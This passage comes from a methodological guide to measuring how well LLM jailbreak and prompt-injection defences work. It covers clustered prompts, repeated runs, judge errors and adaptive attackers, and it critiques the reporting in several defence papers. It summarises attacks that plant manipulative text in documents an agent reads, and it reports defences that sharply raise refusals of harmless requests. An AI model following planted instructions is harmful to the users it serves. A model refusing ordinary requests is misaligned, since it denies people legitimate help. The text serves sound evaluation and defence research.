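A margin of 10 points may not be enough to support a particular claim. Suppose the true success rate is 60% and the team wants to show that the defence works on more than half of vulnerable prompts. With 92 scored prompts, the lower limit is above 50% only if the observed score is about 60% or higher, which happens roughly half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the team needs

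$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx194$$

scored prompts. That means screening 970 benchmark prompts if the undefended model fails on 20% of them, and 3,880 if it fails on 5%.

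## Related prompts, repeated runs and judge errors

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the vulnerable prompts are independent draws from one population and that the judge labels every response correctly. A correct split removes the inflation from tuning but doesn't make either assumption true. If either is false, a confidence interval can be too narrow or centred on the wrong value.

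### Groups of similar prompts

Benchmark authors often write several wordings of one request, or put many requests into the same jailbreak template. A defence that stops one wording is then likely to stop the others. Suppose the team's 40 vulnerable prompts are really 10 requests in four wordings each. Let $m$ now stand for the number of prompts in a group, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same group under one setting. Each outcome has variance $\sigma^2=\theta(1-\theta)$, so the number of successes in a group has variance

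$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If the prompts were independent, only the first term would remain. Statisticians call the factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. With groups of four and $\rho=0.5$, the design effect is 2.5, so the 40 prompts give the same precision as 16 independent ones.

For a success rate of 60%, the standard error is then 12 percentage points instead of 8. A Wilson interval based on 16 prompts runs from 36% to 80%, compared with 45% to 74% for 40 prompts. If the team ignores the groups, its 95% interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time, by the normal approximation.

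Perfect scores are also less informative when prompts are related. If the four wordings of each request always succeed or fail together, 40 successes in 40 prompts are equivalent to 10 in 10, and the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate is 26% rather than 7%.

Adding more wordings helps very little. With 10 groups and $\rho=0.5$, the effective sample size cannot exceed $10/0.5=20$, however many wordings each request has. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 1,343 attacks on AI agents from 90 cases, or about 15 per case. If attacks on the same case had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 170.

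### Splitting and resampling whole groups

Keeping related prompts on the same side of a split is especially important here. If a five-fold split ignores which prompts are related, more than 99% of prompts have another wording of the same request among the prompts used to choose the setting.

The resulting bias can be large. In the example of 12 settings with a true rate of 60%, suppose each setting's outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 within groups. If the team holds out 20 prompts at random, ignoring the groups, the winning setting's held-out score averages about 70% under the normal approximation. That is 10 points too high, nearly the same bias as reusing all 40 independent prompts. Holding out five whole groups instead removes the bias. For five-fold cross-fitting, each fold should contain two whole groups.

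Researchers can check for this kind of leak by running cross-validation with and without near-duplicates kept in the same fold. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, did this for a proprietary detector of malicious prompts, using 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. Their main run assigns each sample to a fold separately, and a second run keeps near-duplicates together. They treat the difference between the two scores as an estimate of the leak. In an earlier version of the second run, the share of malicious prompts varied between folds, which also affected the difference, so they revised it to keep that share similar.

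They find near-duplicates by comparing overlapping five-character strings, which catches copied text but would miss a reworded request. A team that knows which request or template each prompt came from should group the prompts by that source instead.

A bootstrap must also resample whole groups. If it draws individual prompts, it treats related wordings as independent and makes the interval too narrow. Goehausen and Sousa's bootstrap draws individual samples within each dataset and class, so their confidence intervals don't account for the near-duplicates that their second run keeps together.

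With only 10 groups, even a group bootstrap is unreliable. It underestimates the standard error by about 5% and ignores the uncertainty from estimating it with so few groups. If the group averages were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would have about 90% coverage. But each group has only four prompts, so its average can take only five values (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), and the interval has zero width whenever all ten averages are the same. Suppose a defence has a true success rate of 95% and the groups' rates follow a beta distribution with $\rho=0.5$. About 35% of the time, it will succeed on all 40 prompts and the bootstrap interval will contain only 100%.

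A simple alternative is to treat the 10 group averages as the data and use Student's $t$-distribution with nine degrees of freedom. In the example, a typical interval runs from 32% to 88%. This is wider than the Wilson interval based on 16 prompts because it doesn't require a known value of $\rho$, which is hard to estimate from 10 groups. The $t$ interval also shrinks to a point after a perfect score, so the team then needs the binomial limit for 10 results.

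### Several responses to one prompt

Responses to the same prompt also form a group. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the defended model handles prompt $i$ safely on any one run. If a team draws $R$ responses to each of $n$ independent prompts, the variance of its success rate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q_i)}{n}+\frac{E[q_i(1-q_i)]}{nR}$$

The first part comes from the choice of prompts, and the second from the model's variation between runs. More responses reduce only the second part.

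Suppose the success rate is 60%, with a variance of 0.16 between prompts and 0.08 within them. For 40 prompts, the standard error is 7.7 points with one response per prompt, 6.6 with five, and 6.3 with unlimited responses. With one response to each of 200 independent prompts, it would be 3.5. A team that counts five responses to each of 40 prompts as 200 independent results therefore reports an interval about half as wide as it should be.

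*The Safety Operator* calculates its intervals from repeated responses to fixed prompts, so they leave out the variance between prompts. One optimised instruction lowered attack success on 100 test prompts by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.0 to 6.7. If the reduction came from four prompts on which the attack stopped succeeding, a Bonett–Price interval for new prompts would run from −0.7 to 8.6 points and include zero.

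In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much refusals vary between runs. The study tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. Even with greedy decoding (temperature 0), 5% to 12% did.

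For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then calculated how often the majority label from a few responses agreed with the majority from the full set:

| Responses used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | full set | full set | full set | full set | 96.3% |
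| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate agreement because the full set includes the responses being checked. They also cover all 876 requests, most of which the model refused nearly every time. In all four models, the requests with higher compliance rates also had less consistent labels, so agreement on vulnerable prompts is probably lower. The 112 requests about copyrighted text had the least consistent labels, and the model complied in 46% of its responses to them. A set of vulnerable prompts could easily contain many of these requests, which would make the set noisy and fill it with related prompts.

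Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more at high temperatures. That is sensible for deciding whether a particular prompt is vulnerable. Repeats are less important for estimating an average rate, because one response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate. If the team can collect 200 responses and has enough vulnerable prompts, it should use 200 prompts once each. Repeats are worthwhile when no more prompts are available.

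### When the judge is wrong

A judge makes a false negative when it misses a failure and a false positive when it flags a safe response. Let $f$ be the share of failures it misses and $g$ the share of safe responses it flags. If the true defence success rate is $\theta$, the expected observed rate is

$$\theta(1-g)+(1-\theta)f$$

Suppose a defence succeeds on 24 of 40 vulnerable prompts, and the judge misses 4 of the 16 failures but raises no false alarms. The judge then counts 28 successes, so the defence's success rate appears to be 70% instead of 60%. Testing more prompts would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

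The fresh undefended run that corrects for regression to the mean in screening can also help correct for failures the judge misses. If the undefended model truly fails on all 40 prompts again, the same judge should find about 30 failures. It finds 12 with the defence, which gives the correct reduction of 60%. This works only if the judge has no false positives and misses the same share of failures in both runs. A defence can easily change that share, for example by making the model bury harmful instructions among warnings.

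Judges often disagree about such borderline responses. Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses. They agreed on 89.1%, but the Llama judge found full compliance in 5.6% of responses and the Claude judge in 8.3%. In the most common disagreement, the Llama judge labelled a response a refusal and the Claude judge labelled it partial help. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and for nine of these requests the Claude judge gave the copies different labels.

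Differences between judges can be much larger in automated red-teaming tools, which send a model many attacks and report how often each kind succeeds. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) used one such tool, the open-source scanner Garak, to run 25 kinds of attack on three models. They scored each response both with Garak's own evaluators, which mostly look for keywords or refusal phrases, and with a language model, Grok-4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses for 22 of the 25 kinds of attack, and on more than half for six.

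Erez and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.2, as a reference to find out which method was better. On the 22 disputed kinds of attack, Garak's evaluators matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok matched it 89% of the time, although Garak's were more accurate on four of the 22. They report that the choice of evaluator can change an attack success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This range assumes that all of Grok's disagreements with the reference go the same way, so it's a limit on the possible error, not a confidence interval.

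The reference also makes mistakes. Erez and colleagues compared it with 200 labels from one human annotator and found 93% agreement, with 10 false positives and 4 false negatives. On those responses, it would overstate attack success by three percentage points.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science*, combines a judge's labels on every response with human labels on a random subset. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge finds a failure in response $i$ and 0 if not, and let $H_i$ be the human label. With $N$ responses and a random subset $L$ of $n_L$ that a person has labelled, the estimated failure rate is

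$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i\in L}(H_i-J_i)$$

The first term is the judge's failure rate, and the second estimates and corrects its error.

Suppose the team wants the attack success rate of the defended model on all 200 benchmark prompts. The judge finds 30 failures, or 15%. A person labels 50 responses chosen at random and finds 11 failures, including all eight that the judge found among those 50. The judge missed three, so the team adds $3/50$, or 6 points, for an estimate of 21%. Its standard error is about 4 points, compared with 6 for the human labels alone, because the judge's labels provide information about the other 150 responses.

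The gain depends on the correlation $r$ between the judge's labels and the human ones. Arawjo uses a refined version that gives the judge's labels less weight when they are poor. In that version, the human labels are worth about

$$\frac{n_L}{1-r^2(1-n_L/N)}$$

labels without a judge. In the example $r^2$ is about 0.66, so the 50 labels are worth about 100. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the method is worthwhile if $r^2$ is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use.

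Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged responses. Fifteen labels is a bare minimum, because a judge that is wrong 10% of the time would make no mistakes on 15 responses about one time in five, and the team would then see nothing to correct. The responses that people label must also be chosen at random, because labelling only the suspicious ones will bias the correction.

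Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with humans and then use its labels without correction. In Arawjo's simulations with pass-or-fail data, better agreement led to fewer false differences between conditions but did not eliminate them. A judge that is right 95% of the time can still bias a comparison of two defences if most of its mistakes are about one of them.

For a final score on 40 vulnerable prompts, none of this is necessary. A person can read all 40 responses.

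### New kinds of attack

Random folds contain the same kinds of attack as the prompts used for tuning, so they measure how well a defence handles familiar kinds of attack. To estimate how well it would handle new kinds, researchers can leave out a whole dataset or family of attacks at a time.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared two ways of testing classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a model's activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, but 0.912 when Fomin trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out. This means the classifier ranked about 1 pair in 11 wrongly instead of 1 in 250. On three other models, the AUC fell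 by 0.08 to 0.165.

This is probably because a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Of Fomin's 17 datasets, counted after merging two similar ones, six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from the same activations 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell on mixed datasets. On one that was half malicious, it was 94.5% when the training data included prompts from the same source and 69.1% when they did not, although the two figures come from different samples. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

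When whole datasets are left out, each dataset counts as one observation. Fomin's 95% interval for the lower AUC is narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915, because it treats 105,000 prompts as independent. Accuracy on individual left-out datasets ranged from 43% to 99.6%. If the 17 datasets were a random sample of possible datasets, a $t$ interval for the average accuracy would run from 72% to 89%, and accuracy on a single new dataset could fall well outside that range.

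A defence can also work well on one family of attacks and poorly on another within the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues planted false or manipulative text in documents that an agent had to read, using different kinds of argument for the same harmful action. They tested a defence that detects and removes such text. It cut attack success from 15.0% to 2.4% when the text was a direct instruction to the agent. The rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1% for false claims about the current situation, such as the size of an authorised refund, and from 12.4% to 9.5% for misinterpretations of something the agent had seen. A team that tuned and tested only on direct instructions would greatly overestimate the defence's protection against the other two.

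With 40 vulnerable prompts from five attack families, the team can use each family as a fold in cross-fitting. The pooled score then estimates success on families not used to choose the setting. This estimate is based on only five families, so the team should report each family's result separately.

### Attackers who adapt

A confidence interval from a fixed set of prompts estimates an average over prompts like those in the test. It does not bound the success rate of an attacker who adapts to the defence, because that attacker can study the defence, try many prompts and keep whichever one works. Fomin likewise notes that testing on left-out datasets does not measure robustness to adaptive attackers, and cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences.

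Repeated attempts alone can make an unlikely success likely. An attacker who also learns from each failed attempt can do better, and the test prompts don't show how much better.

A team can include adaptation in its test by fixing an attack program and a budget of attempts in advance, then running the program against the final defence on each held-out request. A binomial interval would apply to the success rate of that program with that budget. The interval's lower limit also applies to any attacker who can run the same program, but attackers with a better program or a larger budget may exceed its upper limit.

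## How small-sample results are reported

Readers can check a defence's success rate for these errors only if the researchers publish enough detail. Many recent papers report a confidence interval with each rate, which is much better than a percentage alone, but the interval often doesn't account for tuning, screening or run-to-run variation.

### What published intervals cover

Five defence papers from 2025 and 2026 show the range of practice. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* gives Wilson intervals based on 20 to 40 prompts per combination of model, defence and attack. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, used ten prompts to test whether a model still refuses harmful requests after being fine-tuned on harmful examples. *Membrane* uses 320 harmful prompts for each type of attack on a chat model to test a filter that stores descriptions of past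 attacks. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *META-SECALIGN*, trained models to ignore instructions planted in documents and web pages. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, compared filters meant to stop students getting complete solutions from a programming tutor.

| Study | Example of a result and its 95% interval | Allows for tuning? | Allows for screening? | Allows for run-to-run variation? |
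|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* | 0 failures in 40: 0–9% | No | No screening | No |
| Akram and colleagues | 5 refusals in 10: 24–76% | No | No undefended baseline | No, but one setting has a repeat run |
| *Membrane* | 0 failures in 320: 0–1.2% | For the stored attacks, not for design choices | No screening | No, but the spread over three seeds appears separately |
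| Chen and colleagues | 0 failures in 84: 0–4.3% | For the training examples, not for design choices | No screening | No |
| Maiorano | 0 failures in 369: 0–0% | Only for one filter's threshold | Baseline assumed, not measured | No, but ten newly generated datasets gave the same ranking |

None of these papers selects prompts because the undefended model failed on them once, so regression to the mean doesn't inflate their results. However, each rate also counts prompts that the model would have handled safely anyway. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, for example, defines the defence success rate as one minus the attack success rate on all prompts. By that definition, one of its models has a defence success rate of 77% with no defence.

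According to a note added to that paper in November 2026, its empirical results are not supported because of errors in the evaluation code. Confidence intervals don't account for such errors. The paper is still an example of how researchers report small samples, but its figures for CAST on Mistral-7B are no longer evidence that a defence can break safe prompts.

### Zeros and missing counts

A result of 0% needs an upper confidence limit. *Membrane* reports an attack success rate of 0.0% for one attack, gives the Wilson upper limit of 1.2%, and warns readers not to treat the zero as a guarantee.

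Maiorano used a bootstrap, which gives a zero-width interval after a perfect score. NeMo Guardrails, an existing filtering system, blocked all 369 attacks, and the paper reports an interval of 0–0% for the share that got through. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/369, or 0.8%. In the same table, a filter that blocked none of 111 harmless questions has an upper limit of 2.70%. This equals 3/111, so it seems to come from the rule of three, although the table describes its intervals as bootstrap intervals. A reader would wrongly conclude that only the first zero is certain.

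Chen and colleagues give Clopper–Pearson intervals for their main results, calculated from counts they recovered from rounded percentages. They multiplied each percentage by the number of samples and rounded to the nearest whole number. This works for small benchmarks. With 84 samples, consecutive counts differ by 1.2 percentage points, so a rate printed to one decimal place identifies the count. But on a benchmark of 31,134 samples, a printed rate of 0.2% could mean 47 to 77 successful attacks. Chen and colleagues call the intervals approximate, and publishing the counts would have made them exact.

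Counts can also show how little evidence a percentage provides. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, Chen and colleagues report that the attacker's task was completed in 2.4% of cases without the defence (2 of 84) and 0% with it (0 of 84). The exact McNemar test on this difference gives $p=0.5$. A less strict measure counts the cases in which the agent began to follow the planted instruction at any point. That count fell from 17 to 1, which is much stronger evidence.

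The 84 cases are also related, because they combine 42 planted tasks with only two user tasks. If the two cases for each planted task always had the same outcome, there would be only 42 independent results, and the upper limit after a perfect score would be 8.4% instead of 4.3%. Even that limit is weak evidence of how the defence would perform on other user tasks.

### Tuning that the interval leaves out

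Maiorano set aside 20% of the queries to choose a threshold for Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting malicious prompts, aiming to block at most 1% of harmless questions. Scoring on the remaining queries revealed that the classifier exceeded this limit, blocking 4 of 111 harmless questions (3.6%). The set used to choose the threshold could have contained at most about 28 harmless questions. A classifier that blocks 3.6% of harmless questions would block none of 28 about a third of the time, so that set was too small to check a 1% target.

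The main filter in the study did not get the same treatment. It includes 30 hand-written text patterns, which Maiorano refined repeatedly so that they would not block ordinary student questions. The paper does not mention a separate set of prompts for this refinement, and it lists examples of the questions the patterns had to allow as part of the holdout set. Tuning may therefore partly explain the filter's perfect score of 0 blocked questions in 111. The size of the benchmark is also unclear, because the paper gives 480 queries as both the total and the number left after removing 20%, which would be 384 if the total were 480.

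The study's baseline is also an assumption. The "no defence" row shows all 369 attacks getting through, which is true by definition when there is no filter, but it doesn't show how many would make the tutor reveal a solution. Maiorano later sent the 171 attacks that had passed the main filter to a language model with a tutor's instructions. The provider's content filter stopped 71 of them, and the model refused or redirected the other 100. According to an automated check, none produced any part of a solution, so none of the 171 was a vulnerable prompt for that tutor. To find out whether the main filter prevented any harm, someone would have to send the tutor the 198 attacks that the filter blocked.

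In the other studies, tuning is harder to see. *Membrane* builds its memory of attacks from a separate set of prompts, which prevents the most serious leak. But it also compares five memory sizes and several versions of the design on the evaluation benchmarks. If those comparisons influenced the final design, the confidence intervals do not account for that selection.

Chen and colleagues likewise trained on separate data, but they designed their method after studying how an earlier defence, SecAlign, had failed on the benchmark tasks. The resulting bias is probably negligible on one benchmark, which has 9,160 cases. It could matter more for the 37 ordinary browsing tasks used to measure usefulness, where the reported fall from 62.2% to 59.5% is a difference of one task.

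### Differences between runs

Akram and colleagues compared every setting of their defence on the same ten prompts. They trained and tested their default setting twice, and after the attack the model refused two of the ten prompts in one run and four in the other. They also tried seven combinations of two strength parameters, and all the refusal rates were between 20% and 40%, the same range as the two default runs. The tables therefore give no evidence that either parameter affects refusals.

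Akram and colleagues' main comparison has the same problem. A simpler version of the defence kept five refusals out of ten and the combined version kept two, which gives $p=0.35$ in a test that treats the two sets of results as independent. Pairing the results by prompt would not make the difference statistically significant, because even in the most favourable case, with three discordant pairs all in the same direction, the exact McNemar test gives $p=0.25$. They estimate that they would need about 40 prompts per version to detect a difference this large.

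In its main results, *Membrane* reports variation over three random seeds separately, as a standard deviation, because the seeds only produce new decisions about the same prompts. But for two other benchmarks of harmless requests, it pools the three seeds before calculating Wilson intervals. If the decisions hardly change between seeds, those intervals are too narrow by a factor of almost $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7.

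Software versions can also change a result. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, one attack's success rate against the same defence was 82% with one set of software versions and 50% with another. With 40 prompts, the Wilson intervals for these rates would be 68–91% and 35–65%, which don't overlap. Neither rate is reliable after the November note, but the gap already suggested that sampling error was not the main uncertainty.

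### Labelling analyses planned after the results

When teams notice something interesting in their results, they should report it, but they need to label the analysis as exploratory because they might have noticed something else if the results had been different.

Suppose the 20 held-out prompts fall into four categories of five, such as fraud and hacking, and the defence has a true success rate of 60% in each. The chance that it succeeds on all five prompts in at least one category is

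$$1-(1-0.6^5)^4\approx0.28$$

A team that finds a perfect score in the fraud category could write that its defence is especially effective against fraud. More than one team in four could make a claim like this about some category even if the defence works equally well in all of them. Readers can allow for this only if the report states that the team looked at four categories and had no prediction about any of them. The team needs new fraud prompts to test the claim.

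A useful label includes what the team had already seen and how many other analyses it tried. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* calls its comparison of 175 conditions exploratory. With 175 intervals at the 95% level, about nine would miss the true rate by chance, and the most surprising results are the most likely to attract attention.

Akram and colleagues say in their abstract that the apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety is an observed pattern that the data do not statistically resolve. But later in the paper, they recommend different versions of the defence for different products based on that pattern. Papers should repeat this kind of caution wherever they make or rely on the claim.

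They handled a faulty measure more carefully. Their harm score counts words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which also appear in refusals, so a model that stops refusing can seem to become less harmful. They kept the score in the tables, explained the fault and stopped using a combined score based on it to rank the defences. If they had deleted the harm score, readers could not have known that the main safety measure was chosen partly because this one had failed.

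Reports should be equally open about a change of judge. Chen and colleagues state that, for one benchmark, earlier versions of their paper used a cruder text match to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Ideally, a report also gives the result under the old rule, so readers can see how much the change mattered. This is easier with a written record to compare against, such as the fixed plan in *CounterSteer* or the dated amendments in *Fool's Gold*.

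### What a report should contain

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Screening rule | The number of undefended responses per prompt, the judge, the definition of a failure, and how many selected prompts failed again in a fresh run |
| Counts at each stage | Prompts in the benchmark, vulnerable prompts, exclusions with reasons, prompts for tuning and prompts for scoring |
| Settings tried | Every setting, including abandoned ones, and the source of the data behind any fitted part |
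| Split | Whether the team divided prompts, requests, templates or attack families, with the number of folds and the random seed |
| Estimand | The setting or procedure that the rate describes, the population of prompts, the attack and the number of attempts |
| Interval | The method and level, the number of independent results, and the sources of variation it leaves out |
| Deviations | Every change to the plan, whether it came before or after the results, and the result under the original plan |
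| Side effects | Benign refusals and failures on previously safe prompts, both with and without the defence |

The estimand is easy to overlook because a percentage seems self-explanatory. In Maiorano's study, 46% of attacks got past the main filter. This figure averages 25% for attacks in English and 73.5% for attacks in Portuguese, so it describes neither group of students and would change with the mix of languages. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, an attack counts as successful if any of six versions works. This reasonably models a persistent attacker, but the result isn't comparable with a rate based on a single attempt.

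Safety defences can make a model refuse many more harmless requests. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write down whether they will comply or refuse before they answer, as a defence against attacks spread over several messages. With one version of the training, the average share of safe responses from a Llama model rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one benchmark and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but they report the figures, so readers can reach their own conclusion.

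The report should also name the set of benign requests. *Membrane* refused only 3–6% of the harmless requests that its developers wrote to match the attacks on chat models, but 33.5% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, an outside collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The same filter without its memory refused 56.9% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests.

If the team also publishes the result for every prompt and setting, readers can check exclusions and repeat the choice of setting.

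### Model reports for the running example

The report below uses the five-fold results from the earlier worked example, in which settings 4 and 9 each succeeded on 28 of the 40 vulnerable prompts. The figures for the fresh undefended run and the benign requests are invented to complete the report.

> The team ran the undefended model once on each of 200 benchmark prompts, and it failed on 40. The team then compared 12 settings (four layers at three strengths), all fixed before the first run. It divided the 40 prompts at random into five folds of eight, using seed 417. No two prompts came from the same request. For each fold, the team chose the setting with the most successes on the other 32 prompts. It chose setting 4 for three folds and setting 9 for two. The chosen settings succeeded on 24 of the 40 prompts, or 60% (95% Wilson interval 45–74%). The interval treats the results as independent,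 so its coverage may be below 95%. The 60% figure estimates the average success rate of the five choices. The team plans to deploy setting 4, which tied with setting 9 across all 40 prompts and won under the tie-breaking rule. In a fresh undefended run, the model failed again on 36 of the 40 prompts, compared with 16 under the chosen settings. On the other 160 prompts, it failed on 4 in that run and on 5 with setting 4. The undefended model refused 5 of 250 benign requests, and the model with setting 4 refused 12. A person checked every response to the 40 vulnerable prompts. All results come from one response per prompt. The team did not depart from its plan.

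The 160 prompts also need to be rerun without the defence, because some of them passed the screening by luck. Otherwise, all five failures would appear to be caused by the defence.

Suppose the team then tests setting 4 on new prompts. Its confirmatory report could read:

> Before running any new prompts, the team published a plan that fixed setting 4, the judge, the interval method and a single test. It then ran the undefended model once on each of 100 unused prompts from the same source, and 20 failed. No new prompt shared a request with the original 200. Setting 4 succeeded on 12 of the 20, or 60% (95% Wilson interval 39–78%). This estimates the success rate of setting 4 on vulnerable prompts from this source, with one attempt per prompt. The interval extends below 50%, so the team does not claim that the defence prevents most failures. In a fresh undefended run, 18 of the 20 prompts failed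 again, compared with 8 under setting 4. The difference is 50 percentage points (95% Bonett–Price interval 18–73), based on 11 prompts that failed only without the defence and one that failed only with it. Of the other 80 prompts, 2 failed in each run. On 250 new benign requests, refusals rose from 6 to 11. A person checked every response to the 20 vulnerable prompts. The team did not depart from the plan.

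With the data from the first report, the team could also have written this:

> Our defence blocks 70% of jailbreaks (95% CI 55–82%, n = 40), significantly more than half, with no loss of helpfulness.

Setting 4 succeeded on 28 of 40 prompts, and 55–82% is the correct Wilson interval for that result. But the team chose setting 4 because of its score on these prompts, and the statement leaves out the other 11 settings. The cross-fitted score was only 60%. A Bonferroni interval for 12 settings runs from 47% to 86%, so the data do not show that the defence works on more than half of vulnerable prompts.

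"70% of jailbreaks" also suggests a rate for all attacks, but the 40 prompts are only those that the undefended model failed in a single run. It passed four of them in the fresh run, still without any defence. The claim about helpfulness is wrong as well, since refusals of benign requests rose from 5 to 12 in 250.
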